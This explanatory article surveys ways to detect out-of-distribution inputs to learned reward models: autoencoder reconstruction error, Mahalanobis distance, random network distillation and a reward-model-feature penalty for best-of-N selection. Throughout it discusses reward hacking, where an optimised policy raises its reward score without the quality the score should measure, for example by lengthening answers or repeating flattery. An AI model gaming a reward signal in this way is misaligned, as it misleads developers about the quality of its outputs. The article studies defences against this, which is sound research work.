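# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to learned reward functions: autoencoders, density models and ensembles compared

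## What is a learned reward function, and what does it mean to leave its training distribution?

A learned reward function, or reward model, is a neural network trained on judgements by people (or by another AI system) to score how good an outcome or an answer is. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but almost anyone can pick the better of two replies. They use the scores to steer a policy, the system that acts or writes the answers. The scores can be unreliable when the policy produces answers unlike those the raters compared. The reward model still scores these answers, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the training data included thousands of similar comparisons or none. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify such inputs using some other signal.

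### Training from comparisons

Raters see a prompt x with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The usual recipe, which *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out before comparing ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, assumes that these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the chance of a preference to the difference between two scores:

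P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A to prompt x, and σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

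Suppose the network gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 0.69. If the rater picked A, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit this comparison equally well, so the data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, as *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. A score of 1.2 therefore means little on its own, and comparing scores between separately trained reward models requires fixing the constant first. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of answers that appear in no pair. If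 raters compared only short answers, the score of a 3,000-word answer depends entirely on how the network generalises.

### How optimisation moves the inputs

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected answers are no longer typical of it. With N = 512, the selected answer is of a kind that appears once in several hundred draws. The usual measure of this shift is the KL divergence, which grows as one set of output probabilities moves away from another. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a bound of about 1.8 at N = 16 and 5.2 at N = 512.

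Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This cycle repeats, usually with a KL penalty for drifting from the initial policy. Both methods select for errors that raise the reward model's score as well as for real quality. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets a high score without the quality that the score was meant to measure.

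Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern when they applied ordinary best-of-N to school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by N = 512.

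Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise, but the true reward still rises, at half the rate of the score if the true reward and the noise have equal variance. They expect the main cause of the fall to be answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where this helps. This is their interpretation of their curves, and relying on a detector assumes that it is correct.

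More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward that M comparisons can support grows no faster than the square root of log M. This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in their setting the data give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, which this setting rules out. Even so, experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Over that 500-fold range, the square root of log M grows by only about 40%.

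### Out of distribution relative to what?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a reference distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that deals mostly with image classifiers, treats OOD inputs as departures from a stated in-distribution. It separates covariate shift, where the inputs change in style or domain, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. A reward model has no classes, so covariate shift is the kind that applies to it. One still has to choose which dataset to measure the shift from, and for a reward model there are at least four candidates.

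**The preference data** is the most direct choice of training distribution, because it contains the answers on which the model's scores were fitted to human labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, uses this choice to define a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it does so on the optimised policy's answers. However, developers do not always release the preference data.

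A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, and its pretraining data continue to influence its scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. Given a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, one model scored variants of "Love" highest and the other scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Pretraining may also help a reward model judge kinds of input that raters never compared. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated both the source texts and the summaries into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy at picking the preferred summary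 fell from 72.3% to 64.4%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing, and they conjecture that multilingual pretraining kept it from falling further. But pretraining data are an awkward reference for a detector, because it is hard to say what lies outside them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on stories without typos and then adding typos.

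**The reference policy's outputs** are the answers that the policy gives before any optimisation. They are easy to collect, and Yu and colleagues use them as a proxy for the reward model's training data, though only a loose one. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 prompts from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback, several language models gave their own answers a higher probability than the dataset's answers in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues note that preference data generally do not come from the policy that developers later optimise, so a policy can stay close to its starting point and still be far from anything the raters saw. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the training data did match the policy's outputs, because the comparisons were between the policy's own answers. The match between reward model and policy also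 seems to matter in practice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues found in *RewardBench 2* (2025) that results after reinforcement learning can degrade significantly when the two are built from different base models.

A detector can check only whether the prompt is unusual and ignore the answer, but it will then miss shifts in the answers. In tests by LeVine and colleagues, translating only the answers lowered the reward model's accuracy by nearly 7 points, compared with 2 points for translating only the prompts. A prompt-only detector also can't improve best-of-N selection. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so a penalty based on the prompt alone lowers every score equally and doesn't change which answer is selected. The detector can still warn an operator about unusual prompts.

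The choice of reference data can reverse which answers a detector flags. For example, the preference data might consist of plain paragraphs from an older model, while the current policy nearly always writes bulleted lists. A detector that uses the preference data as its reference would flag almost every new answer. If it used the policy's own outputs instead, it would treat lists as normal and flag the rare plain paragraph, even though the reward model has the most evidence about that kind of answer.

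### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the data. For example, raters may split evenly between two equally good summaries, one brisk and one detailed, and collecting another thousand votes would not resolve the disagreement. This noise can be large. When Aouad and colleagues simulated raters who choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from those of a rater who always picks the better answer.

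Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data could remove it. For example, if raters never compared 3,000-word answers, nobody knows how they would judge them without asking. The reward model's output does not distinguish this uncertainty from disagreement among raters. A predicted preference of 0.5 may mean that thousands of votes split evenly, or that the model gave two unfamiliar answers arbitrary scores that happen to be equal.

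More data may not help if it comes from the wrong region. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all the training labels come from one region and are coin flips, while a hidden fact fixes every label in a second region. A single sample from the second region reveals that fact, but no number of samples from the first does. Similarly, a million more comparisons of short answers could leave us not knowing how good very long ones are. This is a practical problem because an optimised policy moves to regions where no labels are being collected.

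Epistemic uncertainty also has no single agreed measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case where only two models remain possible and each is certain of the opposite outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means how many models are still possible. It is also not the same as unfamiliarity. In the experiments of *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), estimated epistemic uncertainty was higher on answers from policies that stayed closer to the reward model's training data. The paper measured closeness by the angle to one average point, which is a crude summary of a varied dataset, so the result is a reason to doubt that uncertainty tracks unfamiliarity but doesn't disprove it.

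### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An OOD score is a number that should be higher the less an input resembles the reference data. To use the score, someone must choose a threshold and flag every input that scores above it. The table gives invented scores for nine answers, four of them truly OOD.

| Answer | Truly OOD? | OOD score | Flagged at 0.50 | Flagged at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | yes | yes |
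| 2 | yes | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | 0.40 | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | 0.35 | no | yes |
| 7 | no | 0.30 | no | no |
| 8 | no | 0.20 | no | no |
| 9 | no | 0.10 | no | no |

Recall is the share of OOD answers that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar answers that it flags. At a threshold of 0.50, recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and the false positive rate is 1 out of 5, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 catches all four OOD answers but also doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

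AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one OOD and one familiar answer, and the OOD answer has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

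A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless when OOD inputs are rare, a weakness of the metric that Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge. Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 are OOD. At the 0.50 threshold, a detector with the error rates above would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

Many papers also report FPR@95, which is easy to misread because it usually counts familiar inputs as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, so a lower value is better.

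LeVine and colleagues give an early example of applying these measures to a reward model. Their detector used only the reward scores of the two answers in a pair, and it reached an AUROC of 0.73 when only the answers were in a foreign language and 0.63 when only the prompts were. Under its formula, pairs with higher rewards count as more familiar. This is a serious defect for detecting reward hacking, because a policy that increases its reward also becomes less likely to be flagged.

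Other detectors use more than the reward. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. The detector checks whether an autoencoder trained to rebuild the reference data can rebuild this input too. A density model assigns a probability to every possible input, so it estimates how likely this one would be if it came from the same source as the reference data. An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models, and the detector checks whether they give the input the same score.

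## Does an autoencoder's reconstruction error reveal unfamiliar inputs?

An autoencoder's reconstruction error reveals many unfamiliar inputs, but it misses some that look nothing like the training data. Most of the patterns in these misses come directly from how the method works.

### Compressing and rebuilding

An autoencoder is two networks trained together. The encoder f turns an input x, written as a list of D numbers, into a shorter list of d numbers, the code. The decoder g turns the code back into D numbers. Because d is smaller than D, the code is a bottleneck. It has no room for every possible input, so the two networks can reach a low error on the training data only by exploiting regularities in it. Training minimises the average of

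s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

over the reference data. This is the squared difference between the input and its rebuilt version, summed over all D numbers. After training, s(x) serves as the OOD score.

To set a threshold, the operator computes s(x) for familiar inputs that were not in the training set and picks, say, the value that 95% of the scores fall below. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training examples better than new examples of the same kind, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low and would raise more false alarms than intended.

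In a toy dataset from *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025), every familiar input is a pair of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). The encoder can store each pair as one number, its average, and the decoder can write that number twice, so familiar pairs have zero error. The unfamiliar pair (3, 1) has an average of 2 and comes back as (2, 2). Its error is 1 + 1 = 2, so the detector flags it.

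The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs lack the regularities of the training data, so the autoencoder reconstructs them badly. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) makes the stronger claim that autoencoders inherently generalise poorly because their codes are as small as the training data allow, so the error can be used as a distance from those data.

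Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trace the basic reconstruction-error method to work by Japkowicz and colleagues in 1995. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, credit Sakurada and Yairi with a pioneering neural version in 2014. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used the method much as one might for a reward model. Their robot used one network to predict collisions from camera images and a separate autoencoder to measure how familiar each image was. When an image was novel, the robot ignored the collision network and fell back on a safe default behaviour. In familiar surroundings it could rely on the network's predictions, and it drove 50% faster than with the safe default alone.

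### Outliers that come back intact

The method's main failure is a low error on an input from outside the training distribution, which Yoon and colleagues call outlier reconstruction. One cause is excess capacity. If the code is as long as the input, the networks can copy the input, and every input gets a low error. *BoRAD* (2026) calls this the identity shortcut.

Reconstruction error can become worse at detecting outliers well before the code is as long as the input. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on images of a single handwritten digit and tested whether reconstruction error separated it from the other nine. With 2 as the familiar digit, the AUROC was 0.90 for a code of 4 numbers, 0.70 for 64 and 0.65 for 798, which is about the number of pixels in the image.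 Shortening the code to 2 numbers also lowered the AUROC, to 0.87. Finding the best length requires examples of outliers, which someone guarding against unknown inputs doesn't have.

A short code does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will have a high reconstruction error either. In the toy dataset, the pair (100, 100) is far from every training example, but the encoder stores 100, the decoder writes it twice, and the error is zero. Bouman and Heskes prove that the same thing happens in every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum. It projects each input onto a flat surface that runs through the data, and it reconstructs any point on this surface exactly. The surface has no edge, so there are inputs with zero error at any distance from the data.

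Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Far enough from the data, moving further no longer switches any of these units on or off, and the network can behave like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes found such regions in small two-dimensional experiments. They also found a related failure in an autoencoder trained on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, which compressed each image to a code of two numbers. Decoding a point away from the training codes produced a shape that was not a digit, and the autoencoder reconstructed this shape with an error of 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every normal image.

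This shape came from a search of the code space, so we can't infer from it how often such inputs turn up by chance. The effect also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and low-error regions sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Because of this variation, a good test result for one autoencoder is weak evidence about the next one trained in the same way, so I don't think the variation makes the finding less worrying.

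Reconstruction error also works poorly on simple inputs. Yoon and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how well the error separated CIFAR-10 images from others. They also trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits and treated the tenth as the outlier. The table gives the AUROC for an ordinary autoencoder and for two modified versions, which the section on repairs explains.

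| Outliers | Ordinary | Variational | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| House numbers | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.920 |
| Clothing | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.819 |
| Faces | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.887 |
| Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Held-out digit (average of ten) | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.955 |

The AUROC of 0.006 means that the ordinary autoencoder rebuilt a plain grey image better than a familiar photograph in more than 99% of pairs. Random noise produces very high error because it can't be compressed. The error seems to depend heavily on how complicated an image is, regardless of the training data.

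The results for individual digits fit this explanation. When Denouden and colleagues trained only on the digit 1, usually a single stroke, the error separated it from the other digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. When Yoon and colleagues held out the 1 and trained on the other digits, the AUROC was only 0.131. For the digit 8, the AUROC was lower when it was the only familiar digit (0.778) than when it was held out (0.902). Simplicity is probably not the only factor, since Yoon and colleagues also suggest that an autoencoder can assemble some held-out digits from parts of others. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

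Outside image recognition, *The Blind Spot of BGP Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness in monitoring internet routing. A badly configured router produces a burst of disorderly messages, which autoencoders are well suited to detect. A large power failure makes the signal simpler, so an autoencoder can miss the failure. For a reward model, a comparable case would be a policy that learns to repeat one flattering sentence.

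The squared error also gives every number in the input the same weight, whether or not the reward depends on it. Suppose inputs have 1,000 numbers, and familiar inputs have a total squared error of around 100, with a standard deviation of 10. An outlier differs from familiar inputs in one number that is decisive for the reward. If the autoencoder gets this number wrong by 3, the total rises by only 9, less than one standard deviation, and the detector would miss the outlier. A harmless change of style that adds 0.1 to the squared error of each number raises the total by 100, or ten standard deviations, and the detector would flag it.

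### Why a small error need not mean a likely input

It is tempting to read the error as a rough measure of improbability, with small errors for common inputs and large ones for rare inputs. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what it measures for one important type. A denoising autoencoder receives an input with random noise added and learns to return the clean original. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and p(x) is the probability density of the data, then the best possible reconstruction r(x) satisfies

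(r(x) − x) / σ² ≈ ∇ log p(x)

and the approximation becomes exact as σ shrinks to zero. The right-hand side is the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction in which the data become more common most quickly. The residual r(x) − x therefore shows which way the data lie and how steeply the log density rises. It doesn't show how high the density is.

This makes little difference for data with a single bell-shaped peak. If the data have mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient at x is −x, so the residual gets longer as x moves away from the centre, and its length is a good OOD score.

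Reconstruction error fails as a measure of unfamiliarity when the data have two peaks. Suppose half the data come from a bell curve centred on −3 and half from one centred on 3, both with variance 1. Few data lie near 0, where the density is about 45 times lower than at either peak. But 0 is halfway between the peaks, so the pulls towards them cancel and the residual is zero. At 2.5, where data are common, the residual is 0.5σ², so a typical data point would be rated less familiar than a point in the gap.

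In an experiment with points along a spiral, Alain and Bengio found that the reconstruction error was close to zero both on the spiral and halfway between its arms. They conclude that the size of the error reflects the slope of the log density. Earlier work had treated the error as an energy, meaning the negative log density up to a constant. Their formula describes an ideal denoiser with very little noise. Real denoisers are even less reliable far from the data, because small amounts of noise never produce training examples there.

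### Repairs

The repair that Denouden and colleagues propose is to check where the code lies as well as how well the decoder rebuilds the input. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code z is from the mean code μ of the training data, in units of the data's spread in each direction:

M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training codes. They divide this distance and the reconstruction error by their respective standard deviations on held-out familiar data, then add the two results. The pair (100, 100) from the toy dataset would no longer pass as familiar, because its code is far from the training codes.

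In the main comparison, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, including from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3 and from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8. It lowered the AUROC for the digit 5 from 0.920 to 0.802, but that comparison used a code of two numbers, the length at which the error alone did best. With a code of 32 numbers, the combined score reached 0.944.

Each of these autoencoders was trained on only one digit. When familiar data form several clusters, the distance from a single mean can miss the same unfamiliar inputs that reconstruction error misses. In the example with peaks at −3 and 3, the mean is 0, so an input at 0, in the empty gap, has a residual and a distance of zero. Preference data contain poems, programs, refusals and much else, and there is no reason to expect their codes to form one cluster. Bouman and Heskes add that outliers can also have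 codes close to those of normal data, in which case no distance between codes will detect them.

Normalisation changes the training instead. Yoon and colleagues turn the error into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω is the sum of the numerator over all possible inputs, which makes the total probability equal to 1. If the autoencoder rebuilds a large range of strange inputs well, Ω grows and the probability of the training data falls. In practice, each training step lowers the error on real data and raises it on inputs, found by random search, that the autoencoder rebuilds well. The error is an energy by construction here, so this method doesn't conflict with Alain and Bengio's result about ordinary denoising training.

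The gains in the table are large, and the hardest cases improve most, but the gains depend on the search method. Yoon and colleagues start the search from decoder outputs, because inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs well tend to lie near what its decoder can produce. When they used a standard method that starts from the training examples, the average AUROC on held-out digits was 0.679, about the same as the 0.677 of an ordinary autoencoder. The search also adds computation to every training step.

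A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a small cloud of codes and pulls these clouds towards a fixed bell-shaped distribution. In the table, this helped with held-out digits but did almost nothing for grey images or house numbers. Another approach makes the decoder work from stored training examples. Yoon and colleagues note that this limits how well the decoder reconstructs outliers but can also raise the error on familiar inputs. Despite these and many other attempts, *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the causes of failure and the conditions for reliability as not well enough understood.

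Diffusion models are the most recent candidates. A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming, and the high levels help detect inputs in the gaps between clusters. In the earlier example with peaks at −3 and 3, noise with a standard deviation of 2 might move the input 0 to 2. An ideal denoiser would then return about 2.4, because the original probably came from the peak at 3, so the error is about 2.4. If the same amount of noise moves the familiar input 3 to 5 or to 1, the error is only about 0.4 or 1.5, so at this noise level the gap no longer looks familiar.

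*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies reconstruction error to offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions. A learned value function, which estimates future reward, tends to overrate actions missing from the record, and the policy then chooses them, a problem that resembles reward hacking. The detector adds noise to a proposed action, denoises it given the current state, and measures the distance between the result and the original action. It flags the action if this distance, the reconstruction error, exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

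On a one-dimensional navigation task, the diffusion detector's score separated familiar from unfamiliar actions more cleanly than a variational autoencoder, an ensemble or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to see how much its output varies. It also detected unfamiliar actions better than the variational autoencoder on standard simulated locomotion tasks. The effect on the final policies was much smaller. The full method averaged 93.2 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 93.0 for the best earlier method, which also relies on a variational autoencoder. The average was about 91.6 when the diffusion detector was used with a uniform penalty on everything it flagged. The rest of the improvement came from not penalizing, or even rewarding, unfamiliar actions that seemed likely to lead to familiar, valuable states.

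The lead was wider on two robotic-hand tasks, 83.6 against 72.7, although scores on one of them varied a lot between the four training runs. In all these experiments the rewards came with the data, and the detector protected a learned value function rather than a reward model trained on human judgements.

### Is the error a form of epistemic uncertainty?

Training an autoencoder uses the answers in the preference data but doesn't use the raters' preferences between them. If every label were reversed, the reward model would learn the opposite ranking, but every reconstruction error would stay the same. The error can therefore serve only as a proxy for uncertainty about the reward, on the grounds that a region without inputs also has no labels.

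Reconstruction error reveals inputs that are unfamiliar to the reward model only if the autoencoder and the reward model learn from the same inputs. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* explicitly relies on this condition. Its world model and policy train on the same data, so an input that is new to one should be new to the other. A developer can easily break the condition by accident, for example by adding 100,000 unlabelled answers from the current policy to the autoencoder's training set. The reconstruction error on such answers will fall, but the epistemic uncertainty about their reward will be as large as before, because the added answers have no labels showing how good they are.

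Part of the reconstruction error isn't epistemic, even with respect to the inputs. An answer that contains a random password stays hard to compress however many such answers the training data include. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) sets out two preconditions for the error to be a valid measure of uncertainty, and recommends making the code as compact as possible while keeping enough power to reconstruct familiar data. This uncertainty is only about whether the input belongs to the training distribution, and Mittag and colleagues warn against treating the error as a calibrated probability of even that.

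### Text and reward models

Most of this evidence comes from images and simulated robots. Text is harder because words are not quantities, so the squared difference between two words has no meaning. One can instead train a language model to reproduce its input and count the words it gets wrong, but a large model can easily copy even text unlike anything in the reference data. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) reports that language models remain prone to this identity shortcut, and has the model predict what comes next instead.

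Even if an autoencoder could not copy its input, its reconstruction error would measure the wrong thing, because the amount of wording that changes is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" into a medical answer may reverse the advice, while a good paraphrase preserves it despite changing nearly every word.

The more promising target is the reward model's features, the internal activations it computes on the way to a score. A developer would run every answer in the preference data through the reward model, record the activations of a late layer, and train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild them. These activations suit an autoencoder because they have a fixed length, squared error makes sense for them, and they depend more on meaning than on exact wording. But the autoencoder can only detect differences that the features preserve. If the reward model maps a bizarre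 answer to the same activations as a good one, the reconstruction error will be the same for both.

No published experiment appears to test whether reconstruction error reveals unfamiliar inputs to a reward model trained on human preferences. Most work on unfamiliar answers uses other methods, such as the ensemble disagreement in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). The closest method is in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which gives the reward model itself a bottleneck. The bottleneck's code keeps information that helps predict the raters' preferences and discards the rest, so it depends on the labels, unlike an autoencoder's code. The method has no decoder to rebuild the answer, so its detector uses the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's code and the codes of answers from the policy before reinforcement learning.

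Answers that showed reward hacking had much larger distances than normal answers from the same optimised policy. GPT-4 labelled answers as reward hacking by looking for common patterns, so the result covers known kinds of hacking. It suggests that a compressed code can be informative about a reward model's inputs, but the experiment did not test whether reconstruction error is too.

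## Can prediction error on the reward model's own features do better?

Yu and colleagues tested prediction error on a reward model's own features by adapting random network distillation, a technique for making game-playing policies explore. Their method prevented much of the damage that reward hacking does to best-of-N selection. It may not have worked by detecting unreliable rewards, however, because familiar answers also seem to have been correct more often in their experiments.

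### Copying a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wanted to reward a policy for reaching situations it had rarely seen. They use two networks. The target T has random weights that never change, so it turns each input into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor P learns to output the same numbers for the inputs collected so far. The squared copying error is the novelty score:

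s(x) = ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

In a test on handwritten digits, predictors were trained on images of zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of a second digit. The more images of the second digit a predictor had seen, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

The toy dataset of equal pairs from the previous section shows how prediction error resembles reconstruction error. Suppose the target computes 3a + b for a pair (a, b), and the predictor starts as a + b. Because the two numbers in every training pair are equal, each training step changes both of the predictor's weights by the same amount. Training ends at 2a + 2b, which matches the target on every training pair. On (3, 1), the target gives 10 and the predictor gives 8, so the squared error is 4. On (100, 100), both give 400, so the error is zero. For any pair, the squared error is (a − b)², exactly twice the autoencoder's reconstruction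 error, so in this linear case both methods miss unfamiliar pairs whose numbers are equal.

The two tasks generally differ because an autoencoder must pass every detail of an input through a bottleneck, while a predictor receives the whole input and only has to compute a fixed function of it. Random passwords therefore always raise an autoencoder's error. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a predictor that cannot represent the target, and training that fails to find the best weights. Only the first indicates novelty. Using a fixed target that the predictor can represent removes the second and third.

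The predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere, which would give every input a low score. Burda and colleagues report that this didn't happen with ordinary gradient-based training on the digits. It does happen in industrial inspection, which uses similar detectors to find defective products. *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues, 2022) found that a predictor built like its target tends to copy it on unfamiliar inputs too. *EfficientAD* (2023) reports that adding training images can make this worse.

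The size of the error is also hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as an unnormalised distance that, unlike a count of past visits, has no clear meaning. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives it a meaning for infinitely wide networks, where the expected squared error equals, up to a factor of two, the variance of the predictions in an ensemble trained on the same inputs. Like reconstruction error, both quantities are independent of the training labels in this limit. The proof requires a random target, and Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens in networks of ordinary width, which learn features during training.

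### Copying the reward model

Yu and colleagues call their method caution, because it penalises the novelty that Burda and colleagues' method rewards. Their predictor is trained to match the first ten layers of the reward model, with those layers' weights frozen. Inspection systems had already used trained networks as targets. In *Uninformed Students* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019), the predictors learn to copy the outputs of a network pretrained on natural images.

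To train the predictor, Yu and colleagues draw answers from the policy to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The predictor is a transformer with simpler blocks than the reward model's, and it learns to output the same activations as the reward model's tenth layer. This takes at most 5,000 examples and no human labels. For an answer y to a prompt x, the corrected score is

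r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

and best-of-N then selects the candidate with the highest corrected score. Computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward.

Yu and colleagues first rescale the reward and the error to have mean 0 and variance 1. In their experiments, λ = 0 means using the reward alone and λ = 1 means using the novelty score alone, so λ is a mixing weight, not the plain multiplier in the formula. At λ = 0.8, the novelty score would count four times as much as the reward. The appendix gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the main results match those for 0.8.

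The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and N went up to 512. The tests covered new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, which extends beyond mathematics. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
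|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Novelty score alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 on all three datasets, by 9.6 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 9.3 on BigBench-Hard. Accuracy still declined at high N, but more slowly. Even on GSM8K, where the paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the other two datasets, the penalised reward at N = 512 did worse than the plain reward at its best N. A developer who knew the best N would have done better there without the detector, although finding it requires problems with known answers.

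### Which features to copy, and how well

Yu and colleagues also ran the original method, which uses a random network as the target, on GSM8K. At a weight of 0.8, accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9% with the random target and 81.0% with the reward model's features, compared with 71.2% for the reward alone in the same experiment. The reward model's features gave higher accuracy than the random target at every weight tested. With the random target, accuracy never exceeded the 78.9% that the reward alone reached at its best N.

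Their explanation is that novelty detection needs features that carry meaning. This is plausible, because nothing trains a random network to respond more strongly to a change in the reasoning than to a change in the wording. A test of depth also supports it. On 100 problems, final accuracy rose from 77% when the target was the reward model's first two layers to 84% when it was the first ten. But the predictor's depth changed too, so the improvement may not come from the features alone.

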